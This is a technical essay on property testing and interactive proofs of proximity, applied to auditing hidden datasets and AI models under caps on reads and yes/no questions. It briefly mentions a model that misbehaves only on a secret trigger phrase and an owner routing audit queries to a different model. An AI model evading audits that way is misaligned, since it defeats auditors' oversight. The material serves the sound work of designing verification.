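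A verifier may also need more reads because it doesn't know where to look. *Some properties are not even partially testable* (2013) gives the example of a string made up of two palindromes, one after the other. Testing for this takes at least order √n reads, but order 1/ε would be enough if the verifier knew where the first palindrome ended. Similarly, testing whether two graphs with n vertices are the same apart from their vertex names takes at least order n reads. If somebody supplied the right renaming, the verifier could check it with order 1/ε reads.

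For some properties, the verifier has to read a fixed share of the object. Goldreich and colleagues showed this with a counting argument. In one version, the property is a set of 2^(n/2) randomly chosen n-bit strings. Nearly all other strings differ from every member of the set in more than 1% of their bits, because the strings within that distance make up a vanishing share of all 2ⁿ. The verifier receives either a random member of the set or a random n-bit string, and has to say which.

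A deterministic adaptive verifier with q reads is a branching plan that specifies at most 2^q − 1 positions to read and a verdict for each of the 2^q possible sequences of answers. There are therefore at most (2n)^(2^q) such plans. *Quantum Property Testing* gives the same count. Because the set is random and huge, any one plan almost certainly accepts nearly the same share of the set's members as of all strings, so it can't tell random members from random strings. The probability of a sizeable gap between the two shares is roughly e^(−c·2^(n/2)), for a small constant c. If q is below 0.49n, this probability is negligible even after we multiply it by the number of plans. So for almost every choice of the set, all the plans fail, and by Yao's principle all randomised verifiers fail too. With a million one-bit records, the verifier would have to read more than 490,000.

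Such a set has no description much shorter than a list of its members, so no owner would make this claim. A claim with a short list of possibilities takes few reads to check. *Quantum Property Testing* notes that order log(s)/ε reads are enough for a property with s members. If an owner says that its dataset is one of 1,000 published versions, the verifier can compare random entries with all 1,000 at once. With ε = 0.01, 797 reads are enough.

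### When the verifier can't choose freely

The three-read test requires the verifier to ask for the output on x + y. In active testing, the verifier can do this only if that input is in its random pool. In passive testing, it must use the inputs as they arrive. *On Active and Passive Testing* (Alon, Hod and Weinstein, 2013) compares the number of reads needed for several properties, and Balcan and colleagues did the same for others. The table gives the order of magnitude of these numbers for fixed ε and k much smaller than log n.

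| Claim about a model with n inputs | Any input | Inputs from a pool | Random inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is linear | constant | n/log n | n |
| It is a parity of k inputs | between k and k log k | k log n | k log n |
| It depends on at most k inputs | between k and k log k | at least k log n | at least 2^(k/2) + k log n |
| It depends only on how many inputs are 1 | constant | constant | n^(1/4) |

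The number of reads rises most for linearity. In a pool of a million random inputs with 1,000 bits each, practically no two add up to a third, so the three-read test has nothing to check. As long as no input is a sum of others, every pattern of answers fits some linear function, and the verifier cannot justify rejecting. Random inputs of n bits usually meet this condition until there are about n of them. A verifier with a pool can search it for a smaller group in which one input is the sum of the others, but even the smallest such groups contain about n/log n inputs.

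In some cases, the restriction adds no reads. Suppose a lender claims that its model approves applicants in at most d separate income bands. In a test by Balcan and colleagues, the verifier repeatedly picks a random applicant from the pool, finds another with almost the same income and asks for both decisions. These can differ only if the edge of a band lies between the two incomes, and d bands have at most 2d edges. The researchers proved that a model far from satisfying the claim produces differing decisions noticeably more often than one that satisfies it. The test takes order 1/ε⁴ reads, however many bands there are. A passive verifier needs order √d samples, because it has to wait for applicants with similar incomes to turn up by chance.

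This assumes the verifier can still ask for the model's decisions. If the hidden object is a distribution that the verifier can only sample, different bounds apply to the number of samples needed.

### What makes a property cheap to test

Linearity breaks down into checks of three reads each, and the absence of duplicates into checks of two reads each. The two properties differ in how many checks a bad object fails. A function that is 1% away from linear fails at least 1% of its checks, but the dataset in which every record appears twice fails only about one in a million. A property takes few reads to verify when the verifier can make the reads that the checks require and every object far from the property fails a substantial share of the checks. Rubinfeld and Sudan identified this second condition, which is called robustness.

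Some properties take a number of reads proportional to n, even though they are defined by a fixed list of rules that each involve only three bits of the object.

Submodularity, also known as diminishing returns, is an extreme case. A function that assigns a value to every subset of n items is submodular if adding an item to a set never raises the value by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in that one. A verifier can check this on four sets at a time. But Palit and Yoshida constructed functions that are far from submodular even though only about one check in 2^√n fails, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and the verifier can't predict which ones. For small ε and large n, any verifier needs at least 2^(√n/5) reads.

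Those functions are far from submodular only if distance counts the wrong values and ignores the size of the errors. Each one differs from a submodular function by 2^(1−n) on a quarter of its entries and matches it on the rest. If distance measures the size of the errors instead, known testers use a number of reads that does not depend on n. An auditor who wants to know whether a pricing model has diminishing returns would probably prefer that measure.

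Symmetry often provides the robustness that a list of checks lacks. If a property applies in the same way to every part of an object, violations are less likely to be confined to one small part. *Every locally characterized affine-invariant property is testable* (2012) proves a result of this kind for functions, under conditions that include linearity. For graphs with many edges, Gishboliner and Shapira (2025), in *Polynomial Property Testing*, describe many properties for which the number of reads does not depend on the size of the graph, although the known bounds grow extremely quickly as ε shrinks. Claims about the share of records of each kind are simpler still, because they don't depend on the order of the records, and a constant number of random samples is enough to test them.

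None of this helps if a serious violation occupies a tiny part of the object, as when a model misbehaves only on prompts that contain a secret phrase. Small objects can pose the same problem. If one file in a codebase of 1,000 has faulty cryptography, the violation rate is 0.1%, and a verifier that opens files at random must open 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

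## Do the lower bounds survive when a question may concern the whole object?

A verifier that can ask "Does any of the 1,000 files contain faulty cryptography?" and get a true answer needs to ask only one question instead of opening 950 files. The same is true of every other property, because a property is a set of objects and "Is the hidden object in this set?" is a yes/no question. One true answer is enough whether a tester would need 69 reads, as for the medical claim, or more than 490,000, as for a set of random strings.

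The proofs of the lower bounds fail when a question may concern the whole object. They compare a compliant dataset with a bad one that matches it in most positions, and they rely on a read at a matching position returning the same entry from both. A whole-object question can have different answers for two datasets that differ in only one record. The proof with Alice and Bob also fails. They could simulate a read by exchanging two bits, but to simulate the question "Is h a parity of four variables?" they would have to solve their original problem.

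The lower bounds on reads still apply to whoever examines the records, but they do not set a minimum number of questions the verifier must ask that party.

### When the owner answers

Suppose the owner answers the questions itself and the verifier has no other information about the dataset. The real dataset, x, contains 10,000 medical records. The owner imagines a clean dataset, z, such as x with those records replaced by harmless ones, and answers every question as if it held z.

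Any usable protocol must accept an honest owner of z with probability at least 2/3. The dishonest owner, who holds x, sends the same messages, so the verifier accepts it with the same probability. But soundness requires the verifier to accept the owner of x with probability at most 1/3. No protocol can meet both conditions, however many questions it allows, even if the verifier can ask adaptive questions, toss secret coins and use unlimited computing power.

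The verifier can't catch this owner in a contradiction, as a cross-examiner might catch a lying witness, because all the owner's answers describe one possible dataset. The owner must still be able to answer as a compliant object would, which is easy when the claim is that something is absent. It is harder when the claim is that a model can solve difficult problems and the verifier knows the solutions, because the owner then has to solve the problems somehow.

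Even a few reads that bypass the owner restrict this strategy. If x is 1% away from the property, 110 random reads expose a difference from z two times out of three, as in the test for medical records. But when the hidden object is a model on the owner's servers, the verifier's reads usually go through the owner, who could send them to a different model. Couteau and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model does not change once the audit begins. They list removing that assumption among the most important directions for further work.

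### Provers that send only a few bits

In some interactive proofs, an untrusted prover convinces the verifier with a single bit, which may seem to contradict this argument. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs differ by more than the names of their vertices. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, renames its vertices at random, and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the claim is true, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If it is false, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so the prover guesses correctly only half the time.

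This works because the verifier has both graphs. If they were hidden, the owner could answer about two imaginary graphs. *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) uses the standard definition, in which the prover and the verifier share an input and the verdict depends on that input, so the verifier has the information it needs and lacks only computing power.

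Goldreich and Håstad studied how much a verifier in this position can gain from a short conversation. If the two sides exchange at most c bits, a randomised computer can decide the claim without a prover in time 2^(O(c)) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the input. The computer arranges the roughly 2^c possible conversations in a tree and works out the prover's best reply at each point, estimating the effect of the verifier's coin tosses from a random sample of them. If only the prover's messages have to be short, the theorem is weaker, because the time grows to 2^(O(c log c)) multiplied by a polynomial and the computer also needs an oracle that solves NP problems, those whose solutions are easy to check.

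Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) strengthened these results in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*. They showed, for example, that a prover probably can't prove claims from NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, in a fixed number of messages if the total number of bits it sends grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. One such claim is that a graph is 3-colourable. If a prover could do this, the polynomial-time hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty, would collapse, which complexity theorists consider highly unlikely. They also showed that, for suitable error probabilities, the claims a prover can establish with one bit are exactly those that have statistical zero-knowledge proofs, in which the verifier learns practically nothing except that the claim is true.

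These theorems compare a short conversation with what the verifier could compute alone from the input. With a hidden dataset, the verifier has no input to compute from, so the theorems do not establish limits on what forty yes/no answers can certify. They are more relevant to a model with published weights, where the verifier has the whole object but lacks the resources for the computation.

*Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) proves a lower bound for a verifier that reads q entries of a hidden input and exchanges c bits with an untrusted owner. The proof extends the counting argument for properties made of random strings by adding branches for messages and coin tosses to the verifier's plan of reads. This gives at most 2^(2^(O(q+c)) · log n) strategies, too few for any of them to work unless q + c is proportional to n. A verifier can roughly match this bound by having the owner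 send a copy of the entire dataset and comparing random entries with the original. If the owner were sure to answer truthfully, one answer would settle the same property.

### What commitments and sealed hardware restore

Hashes like those in Rowstron's protocol commit the owner to one dataset. When the verifier asks for record 417,203, the owner must reveal it along with data showing that it went into the hash. The verifier can then rely on its reads of the committed dataset, and the guarantees of property testing apply.

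The commitment doesn't make the owner's other answers reliable. An owner can commit to a dataset with 10,000 medical records and still answer "no" when the verifier asks whether it contains any, and the hash won't reveal the lie. Joe Kilian's 1992 method solves this problem for precise mathematical properties. The owner writes a proof in a redundant form, so that any attempted proof of a false claim has errors in many places, and commits to it with hashes. The verifier then checks a few random places. Goldreich and Håstad explain that the method works for every claim in NP and that the number of bits exchanged grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

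Kilian's method avoids the limits on short proofs because it only has to withstand owners with limited computing power. There are far more possible datasets than 256-bit hashes, so some clean dataset very probably has the same hash as the real one. An owner with unlimited computing power could find it and go back to answering questions about an imaginary dataset. The search is infeasible for a real owner if the hash function is good.

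Kilian's method can't check whether a record "contains personal medical data" unless somebody first turns that phrase into a formula. Sealed hardware can be used for such claims because a program inside it answers the questions instead of the owner. But the owner still supplies the files, so without hashes the owner could make up a suitable file for each request. With both sealed hardware and hashes, one question is again enough, provided that the program answers correctly and the committed files are the ones the owner actually uses.

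### When each answer rests on a limited number of reads

An honest answerer may be unable to examine everything before it replies. Suppose it computes each answer from at most t reads. We can then treat the verifier and the answerer as a single algorithm, which makes at most kt reads over k questions. If this algorithm meets the two conditions for a tester, it needs at least as many reads as the query complexity Q of the property:

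kt ≥ Q, or k ≥ Q/t.

The lower bounds on reads already hold for an answerer that chooses its reads adaptively, uses randomness and does unlimited computation on what it finds.

Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for Lower Bounds Techniques*, proves a related theorem about converting one object into another. If each entry of the new object depends on q entries of the old one, and the conversion preserves the property and the distance from it, then a lower bound of L reads for the old object implies a lower bound of L/q for the new one. In an audit, the new object would be a table of the answerer's replies to all possible questions. Goldreich's version fixes in advance which entries each reply depends on, while *On Testability of First-Order Properties in Bounded-Degree Graphs* (2023) allows them to be chosen adaptively. Neither work discusses audits by yes/no questions, so the bound on k is an inference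 from the same reasoning, not a theorem from either work.

Rowstron's example caps allow 40 questions with 50 tool calls each, or 2,000 calls in total. If every call returned one record, the bound would give these minimum numbers of questions for a dataset of a million records.

| Claim, and when the verifier must reject | Reads needed | Questions needed, at 50 reads each |
|---|---|---|
| No record is medical; reject at 1% | 69 | at least 2 |
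| No record appears twice; reject if every record does | more than 800 | at least 17 |
| More than half of the records are in English; reject at 49% | about 1,850 | at least 37 |
| At most 0.9% of records are medical; reject at 1% | about 7,000 | at least 140 |
| The dataset belongs to a large set of random strings | more than 490,000 | more than 9,800 |

Forty questions could therefore be enough for the first three claims but not for the last two. For the medical claim, 2,000 random reads that find no violations rule out a violation rate of 0.15% or higher with 95% confidence, while 40 such reads rule out only a rate of 7.2% or higher. Rowstron's audits averaged about 16 calls per question. At that average, forty questions would provide about 640 reads, which would rule out a rate of about 0.47% or higher if they found no violations.

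These numbers are minimums, and the real requirement can be much higher because the answerer compresses 50 reads into one bit. This compression doesn't affect the medical claim, since the verifier only needs to know whether any of the 50 records is medical. But suppose the verifier asks whether any two of 50 random records are identical, and the answerer starts afresh each time. Each question compares 1,225 pairs, so forty questions compare 49,000. If every record appears twice, the verifier finds a duplicate only about 5% of the time. Someone who saw all 2,000 records together could compare almost two million pairs and would find one about 86% of the time. The verifier needs about 900 of these questions to succeed two times out of three, although the bound gives only 17.

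#### Why a search call is not a read

The derivation assumes that each call returns one entry of the hidden object. In Agentic Witnessing, the answerer can also search the whole collection, and the result of a search may depend on every file. If the search works, a single call can find the only medical record among a million. An answer can then depend on more than 50 entries, so the lower bound no longer holds.

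However, the owner runs the search and can leave files out of the results. A dishonest owner can return the results that an imaginary clean dataset would give, which is the same strategy as before on a smaller scale.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the owner says its code implements a certain algorithm, it wants the search to find the relevant file, and the answerer can open that file and check its hash. If the owner says the code contains no hard-coded passwords, an empty search result supports the claim, so the owner has a reason to make the search come back empty. For claims like the second, a cautious verifier should count only the files that the answerer opens itself.

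#### Reads that return a whole file

Opening a file returns all of its contents, so 50 calls can return far more than 50 records. If a million records are stored in 1,000 files of equal size, the answerer can open every file within 20 questions, and the bound gives no useful limit. For larger collections, how much opening a file helps depends on how the owner has arranged the records.

*External Sampling*, by Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, studies this problem for data on a disk, where each access returns a block of B entries. It finds that larger blocks may not help at all in detecting a rare kind of entry. Suppose 1% of the records are medical. If they are spread evenly over files of 1,000, almost any file will contain some. But if the owner groups them so that 1% of the files are entirely medical, opening a random file is no more likely to reveal one than reading a random record. A company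 that has merged a hospital's files into its dataset may well have grouped them this way without intending to hide anything.

The researchers showed that reading whole blocks of B records reduces the number of accesses needed to find duplicates by a factor of about √B, even for the worst arrangement. For the million records in 1,000 files, that arrangement consists of 500 different files, each stored twice. The verifier has to open both copies of some file, which takes at least 27 file openings, compared with more than 800 reads of single records. The number of accesses therefore falls by a factor of about 30, even though each file holds 1,000 records.

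### Questions about sets, parities and counts

An owner may refuse arbitrary questions about the whole dataset but allow a particular form of question, such as "Does any record in this set contain medical data?" Group testing, which began in the 1940s, is the study of such questions. In its classic application, a laboratory mixes blood samples from many people and tests the mixture for an infection. The chemical test checks all the samples at once, and in an audit the answerer must do the same for the records in the set. For now, we assume that all answers are true.

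If the verifier can choose the set, one question about all the records certifies that none is medical. But that question alone can't estimate how many are medical. *The Power of an Example* (Ron and Tsur, 2014) shows how the number of questions needed for an estimate depends on which sets the verifier may ask about. The table gives the order of magnitude of that number for w medical records among n, leaving out smaller factors, if the estimate only has to be correct to within a fixed percentage.

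| Sets the verifier may ask about | All questions chosen in advance | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset only | impossible | impossible |
| Any range of consecutive records | n/w | the smaller of w log n and n/w |
| Any set | log w | log log w |

The adaptive entry for ranges is an upper bound, and Ron and Tsur prove a lower bound that nearly matches it. Asking about ranges chosen in advance is no better than reading single random records. Choosing ranges adaptively helps when medical records are rare. With ten medical records among a million, the number of questions falls from roughly 100,000 to roughly 200, because the verifier can keep dividing any range that contains a medical record. With 10,000 medical records, about 100 single reads are enough for a rough estimate.

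Estimation is much easier when the verifier can ask about any set of records. It can choose a probability from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and form a random set by including each record with that probability. A set that includes one record in 1,000 will probably contain a medical record if there are 10,000 of them but not if there are ten. For a million records there are about 20 probabilities to consider, and a binary search finds the one where the answers change from mostly "yes" to mostly "no" in about five steps. The verifier repeats each step a few times to reduce the effect of chance. Larry Stockmeyer described this approach, and Ron and Tsur later refined the analysis.

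A parity question asks whether a chosen set of records contains an odd number of medical records. If the dataset contains at least one medical record, the answer for a random set is yes with probability exactly 1/2. This is because, once every other record has been included or left out, the last medical record is equally likely to be included or not, and including it changes the parity. Two random parity questions therefore detect even a single medical record with probability 3/4, and ten detect it with probability 99.9%, whereas a verifier that reads individual records has to read at least a third of the dataset's records.

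Parity questions also greatly reduce the number of questions needed for a property that takes many reads to test. Goldreich describes a linear code, a set of n-bit strings that satisfy a list of parity conditions, much like checksums. In a random member of this code, any 5% of the bits look exactly like independent coin tosses. A tester for ε = 0.1 therefore needs more than 0.05n reads, or 50,000 for a string of a million bits. With parity questions, the verifier can combine a random selection of the conditions into one and ask whether the string satisfies it. A string outside the code fails with probability 1/2, so two questions are again enough, even if the string is only one bit away from the code.

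A single question about a count can settle a claim that involves a threshold. For example, "Are more than 9,500 of the million records medical?" distinguishes a rate of 0.9% from a rate of 1%. Doing this by reading individual records would take about 7,000 reads. The verifier can also find the exact number of medical records with 20 questions, one for each binary digit, because every number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits.

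### Certifying and identifying

All these savings concern facts about the dataset as a whole. To find out which records are medical, the verifier has to distinguish many more cases. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k yes/no answers, so k questions can distinguish at most 2^k cases. Certifying a property involves only two cases, so this argument shows only that the verifier needs at least one question.

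Ten medical records among a million can be in any of C(1,000,000, 10) places, where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w items from n. Since

log₂ C(1,000,000, 10) ≈ 177.5,

the verifier needs at least 178 questions to be sure of locating all ten. *Group Testing* (2019) calls this the counting bound. It applies to group tests, parity questions and any other questions with two possible answers. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) notes that it covers adaptive and non-adaptive questions alike, and it also limits how often a shorter series of questions can succeed. With 170 questions, the verifier can distinguish at most 2¹⁷⁰ of the roughly 2^177.5 possible placements, so it locates all ten records less than once in 180 attempts if every placement is equally likely.

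The verifier can almost reach the bound by asking about ranges. If it knows there are ten medical records, it can find each one by repeatedly halving a range, which takes at most 20 questions per record and 200 in total. Asking exactly how many of the medical records are in a set could take fewer questions, because each answer has 11 possible values, from zero to ten, instead of two. This lowers the minimum from 178 questions to 52.

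The difference between certifying and identifying grows with the number of violations. Locating 10,000 medical records takes at least about 81,000 yes/no questions, but 20 are enough to count them. A cap of forty questions therefore prevents the verifier from listing every violation, but not from learning that violations exist. With forty true answers, the verifier could count the medical records exactly and find one of them. If the owner has committed to its records, the verifier could then require it to open that one as proof.

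## How far can an untrusted owner's help reduce the verifier's work?

We assumed that all forty of those answers were true. An owner may lie, but its help can still save a lot of work for a verifier that reads a few records itself. If the owner says that no record appears twice when every record does, a verifier working alone needs more than 800 reads of the million records to notice, but only two with the owner's help.

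To check that no record appears twice, the verifier reads the record at a random position, shows the owner its contents but not its position, and asks where it is stored. If no record appears twice, the owner can look it up and always answer correctly. If every record appears twice, the verifier could have read either copy, so any owner names the wrong position half the time, and two rounds detect the duplication with probability 3/4. Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum describe this protocol in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity* for a closely related property, whether a function from {1, ..., n} to itself is a permutation.

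When an untrusted owner helps the verifier, the exchange is an interactive proof of proximity. The owner may know the whole object but does not see which parts the verifier reads. The error probabilities are the same as a tester's. The verifier is required to accept a compliant object only when the owner follows the protocol, but it must reject an ε-far object whatever the owner does. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced such proofs, and Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson showed how widely they apply in their paper *Interactive proofs of proximity* (2013).

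For the medical claim, the owner's help doesn't reduce the 69 reads the verifier needs. Only one string, a million zeros, satisfies the claim, so the verifier can work out for itself everything an honest owner would say. More generally, Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023) note in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* that even with an owner's help, a verifier needs at least order 1/ε reads, except for degenerate properties. The owner can therefore help most where a verifier working alone would need far more than 1/ε reads.

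### Trading reads for communication

The owner could always send a copy of the entire dataset for the verifier to spot-check, but Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson showed that far less communication is enough for every property in a class called logspace-uniform NC. These are the properties that circuits of moderate size and very small depth can decide, which includes most claims that involve counting, sorting or comparing records. Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead*, give the best known version. For every ε and every t between 1 and n, there is a protocol with

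communication t · polylog(n) and reads O(1/ε + n · polylog(n)/t),

where polylog(n) stands for some fixed power of log n. Other researchers found an error in the original proof, and a corrected version from June 2026 changes the protocol slightly but keeps the theorem.

If t is √n, both quantities are about √n. Their product is at least about n for any t. Goldreich (2026) explains the source of this trade-off in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*. The owner first encodes the dataset as a polynomial, then justifies its claim by going through the circuit layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The verifier does not read the dataset during this stage. It is left with a claim that the polynomial has a certain value at a certain point, and this claim is probably false if the dataset lacks the property.

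However, the verifier can't compute the value without reading everything, and the claim might be true of another dataset that differs from the real one in only a few entries. The parties therefore run many copies of this stage in parallel, which gives t values to check. Any particular dataset without the property matches all t values with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. There are so many datasets within distance η of the real one that ruling them all out requires t of order ηn log n. The real dataset is then at least η away from any that matches, and the verifier needs about 1/η reads to detect this. Communication grows with ηn and reads with 1/η, so their product is about n. The verifier can choose any η up to ε.

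Yael Kalai and Ron Rothblum showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, no protocol with an efficient verifier can bring the product of reads and bits exchanged below order n for every property in the class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a verifier that exchanges only forty bits with the owner would need about 25,000 reads of a million records for the hardest of these properties. But those factors are large at this size, since log₂ n is about 20 and even its square would multiply the product by 400. The theorem describes what happens as datasets grow and doesn't give a practical procedure for a dataset of this size.

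These protocols also need many rounds of messages. Rothblum and colleagues give a two-round protocol, but it takes about n^(3/4) reads and as much communication. They show that, for some properties in the class, any two-round protocol's reads and communication must total at least about √n.

### Proofs in a single message

Sometimes the owner needs to send only one message, as in the non-interactive proofs of proximity studied by Gur and Rothblum. For example, testing whether a string of n characters consists of two palindromes joined end to end takes at least on the order of √n reads without help. The owner can send the position where the first palindrome ends, which takes 20 bits for a string of a million characters. The verifier then compares random characters with their mirror images within each palindrome.

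The verifier doesn't have to trust the owner's choice of boundary. If the string is 1% away from every pair of palindromes, at least 2% of the mirrored pairs don't match, wherever the owner puts the boundary. With 55 comparisons, or 110 reads, the verifier finds a mismatch two times out of three.

Gur and Rothblum show that such proofs can be exponentially more efficient than testers, and that interactive proofs can be exponentially more efficient still. For some properties, even a proof as long as the dataset hardly reduces the number of reads. By contrast, *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish, 2020) cites a property that a verifier can check with a proof of order log n bits and a constant number q of reads, although testing it without a proof takes at least n^(1 − 1/(cq)) reads, for some constant c. The paper proves that the difference can't get much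 larger, because a verifier that makes few reads can work from a random selection of entries instead, and a tester could try every short proof on the same selection.

### When the owner can't read everything either

In the two-read protocol for duplicates, the owner has to find one record among a million. The general theorem also assumes that the owner reads the whole object. This is reasonable for a stored dataset but not for a language model, which nobody can run on every possible prompt.

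Amir and colleagues therefore study doubly sublinear proofs, in which the honest owner reads not much more than a tester would and the verifier reads much less. They found such a proof for permutations, although they had expected that none existed, and the same idea works for duplicates. The verifier picks 10,000 random positions, and the owner reports the record at each. If every record appears twice, about 50 pairs of these positions hold the same record. To hide this, the owner has to lie about at least one position in each pair, so about 0.5% of its report is false. The verifier then needs about 220 reads to catch a lie two times out of three, compared with more than 800 if it worked alone.

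A property can have a doubly sublinear proof only if a tester can check it with few reads, because the tester could play both the honest owner and the verifier, making the few reads each needs. The owner's help therefore moves work from the verifier to the owner without removing it. This can still be useful, because the owner wants the certificate and usually has more resources than the verifier.

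Amir and colleagues studied, among other quantities, the share of ones in a string. Their verifier makes order 1/ε reads, but the owner's reads grow as 1/ε³, and they asked whether 1/ε² would be enough for the owner. Couteau and colleagues proved that it is and applied the result to audits of models, where many claims can be reduced to a share of this kind.

### Audit criteria as averages

We turn an audit criterion into an average by applying a yes/no rule, such as "the output is harmful", to each input and the model's output on it. If φ(x) is 1 when the rule holds for input x and 0 otherwise, the harmful-output rate is the average of φ(x) over the inputs the model receives. Some criteria need several averages.

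| Criterion | What the verifier checks | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is wrong | 1 |
| Harmlessness | How often the output is harmful | 1 |
| Average-case robustness | How often a random small change to the input changes the output | 1 |
| Calibration at one score | Whether, say, 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out positive | 2 |
| Statistical parity | Whether two groups have similar approval rates | 4 |
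| Equal opportunity | The same, among applicants who would repay | 4 |
| Equalized odds | The same, separately for those who would repay and those who wouldn't | 8 |

Statistical parity needs four averages because it compares the approval rates of two groups, and each rate is a ratio of two averages. The rate is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and get approved, divided by the share who belong to the group. Claims about small groups take more questions to verify because dividing by a small share magnifies errors. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, an error of one percentage point in the numerator changes its approval rate by 50 points.

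Ratings also fit this scheme. If a judge gives each output between zero and five stars, the verifier can pick a random whole number from one to five for each output and ask whether it received at least that many stars. In expectation, the share of yes answers equals the average rating divided by five.

The verifier also has to decide how to measure distance from the criterion. Approval rates of 60% and 59% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 2% and 1%. But in the second case one group is twice as likely to get a loan. Couteau and colleagues leave this choice open because it depends on what fairness means in the particular audit.

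### Checking a claim of 2% harmful outputs

Suppose a company claims that 2% of its chatbot's outputs are harmful, but the true rate is 7%. The verifier wants to accept a rate of 2% and reject one of 7%, so the gap g is 0.05. The simplest protocol is a spot check:

1. The verifier collects 1,000 random inputs from real use and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, judges the outputs, and returns 1,000 labels, each either "harmful" or "harmless".
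3. The verifier rejects if the share of "harmful" labels is too far from 2%.
4. Otherwise, it picks 59 of the inputs at random, runs the model on them, judges the outputs itself, and rejects if any label is wrong.

If the sample is representative, 70 of the outputs are harmful. To support its claim, the owner can label at most 20 of them harmful, so at least 50 labels, or 5%, must be false. The probability that 59 random re-checks miss every false label is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The owner has to send its labels before it learns which inputs the verifier will re-check. Otherwise it could label those correctly and lie about the rest.

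In practice the verifier has to allow for chance. An honest owner might find 28 harmful outputs among 1,000 even if the true rate is 2%. If the verifier accepts up to 30, a typical sample with a true rate of 7% forces the owner to falsify only 40 labels, and the verifier needs 74 re-checks. A larger sample reduces this problem. Couteau and colleagues use

m = 8 ln(2/δ)/g²

inputs, which keeps the share in the sample within a quarter of the gap of the true rate, except with probability δ. For g = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 11,805 inputs. The formula covers every possible rate, so it is generous for rates as low as 2% and 7%.

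Without the owner's labels, the verifier could distinguish 2% from 7% with about 185 evaluations, if it accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The labels therefore save at most about two thirds of the work. The saving is much larger for rates near 50%. Suppose a company claims that its model answers half of all questions correctly, and the verifier must reject if the share is 49%. The verifier needs about 27,000 evaluations on its own, but only about 300 if the owner labels a large enough sample. If an expert spends ten minutes on each output, that is 50 hours of work instead of 4,500.

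Labels on a large sample would also help a verifier limited to forty evaluations. With them, it catches the false claim of 2% about 87% of the time and almost never rejects an honest owner. Without them, it could reject whenever it finds two or more harmful outputs, which would catch the false claim 78% of the time but also reject 19% of honest owners.

#### Sending a total instead of all the labels

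In a version based on a protocol by Aaronson and colleagues, the owner first states only the total number of harmful outputs in the sample, instead of sending every label. It then states the number in each half, and the two must add up to the total. The verifier picks one half at random, and the owner splits that half in the same way. They repeat this until a single input is left, which the verifier evaluates.

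If the stated total is too low by 5% of the sample size, the average error per input is 5%. Choosing halves at random preserves this average, so the last label is false with probability at least 5%. The verifier again needs 59 repetitions, each with about ten splits for a sample of 1,000. This saves little or nothing over 1,000 one-bit labels, but the saving becomes important for small gaps. The researchers' main protocol needs on the order of 1/g bits of communication, up to logarithmic factors, if the verifier doesn't also have to send the inputs.

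### What the owner can't take over

Couteau and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better in general. They give three lower bounds.

Even with the owner's help, the verifier needs order 1/g evaluations. Suppose a model has an acceptable rate of harmful outputs, and somebody changes slightly more than a fraction g of its outputs, at random inputs, from harmless to harmful. The owner of the changed model can behave exactly as an honest owner of the original would, so the verifier notices the difference only if it evaluates the model on an input whose output was changed.

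The verifier and the honest owner together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations. Otherwise, a tester could play both roles and estimate the rate with fewer evaluations than estimation requires. The proof covers rates near 50%. A second result is that an honest owner can't be certain to pass unless the two sides together examine a fixed share of all possible inputs, because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

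The third bound concerns the inputs. Suppose everybody knows that a chatbot answers legal questions badly and all other questions well. Its failure rate then depends only on how many users ask legal questions. The owner can say anything about its users, and the verifier can check this only by looking at real inputs. To distinguish two shares of legal questions, it has to count them in a sample that it collected itself. The proof gives a minimum of

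α(1 − α)(1 − 4δ)²/(2g²)

samples, where both rates lie between α and 1 − α and the probability of error is at most 2δ. This holds for any number of messages and evaluations, even if the owner has unlimited access to real inputs.

In the spot check, the verifier therefore needs fewer evaluations but no fewer samples. This helps most when inputs are easy to collect and judging outputs takes a lot of work, as with logged conversations that an expert has to read. It helps little if most of the work is collecting the inputs, as it might be with medical cases.

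The bound gets weaker as α approaches zero. If the owner claims that no outputs are harmful and the verifier must reject rates above 5%, then 59 samples are enough for 95% confidence, because a single harmful output refutes the claim. Telling a 2% rate from a 7% rate is close to this case, which is why a verifier can do it alone with fewer than 200 samples.

### Generated inputs and a public lottery

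The verifier can avoid collecting a large sample if it and the owner agree to use synthetic inputs. Suppose a public program turns any seed of R bits into an input for the model. List the results in a table with 2ᴿ entries, one for each seed, and mark an entry 1 if the model's output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The rate of harmful outputs is then the share of entries that are 1. The verifier can choose any entry, just as it can request any record from a dataset.

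When a generator produces the inputs, the verifier can describe the whole sample to the owner with one short seed and generate only the inputs it re-checks. The verifier then needs order 1/g generator runs and order 1/g evaluations, while the owner needs order 1/g² of each. With real inputs, the verifier would have to collect order 1/g² of them itself.

The owner can also do its share of the work once for many auditors. It first fixes the model, the generator and the criteria. A later public event that nobody can predict or steer, such as a lottery draw, then determines the seeds. For k criteria, the formula for the sample size becomes

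m = 8 ln(2k/δ)/g².

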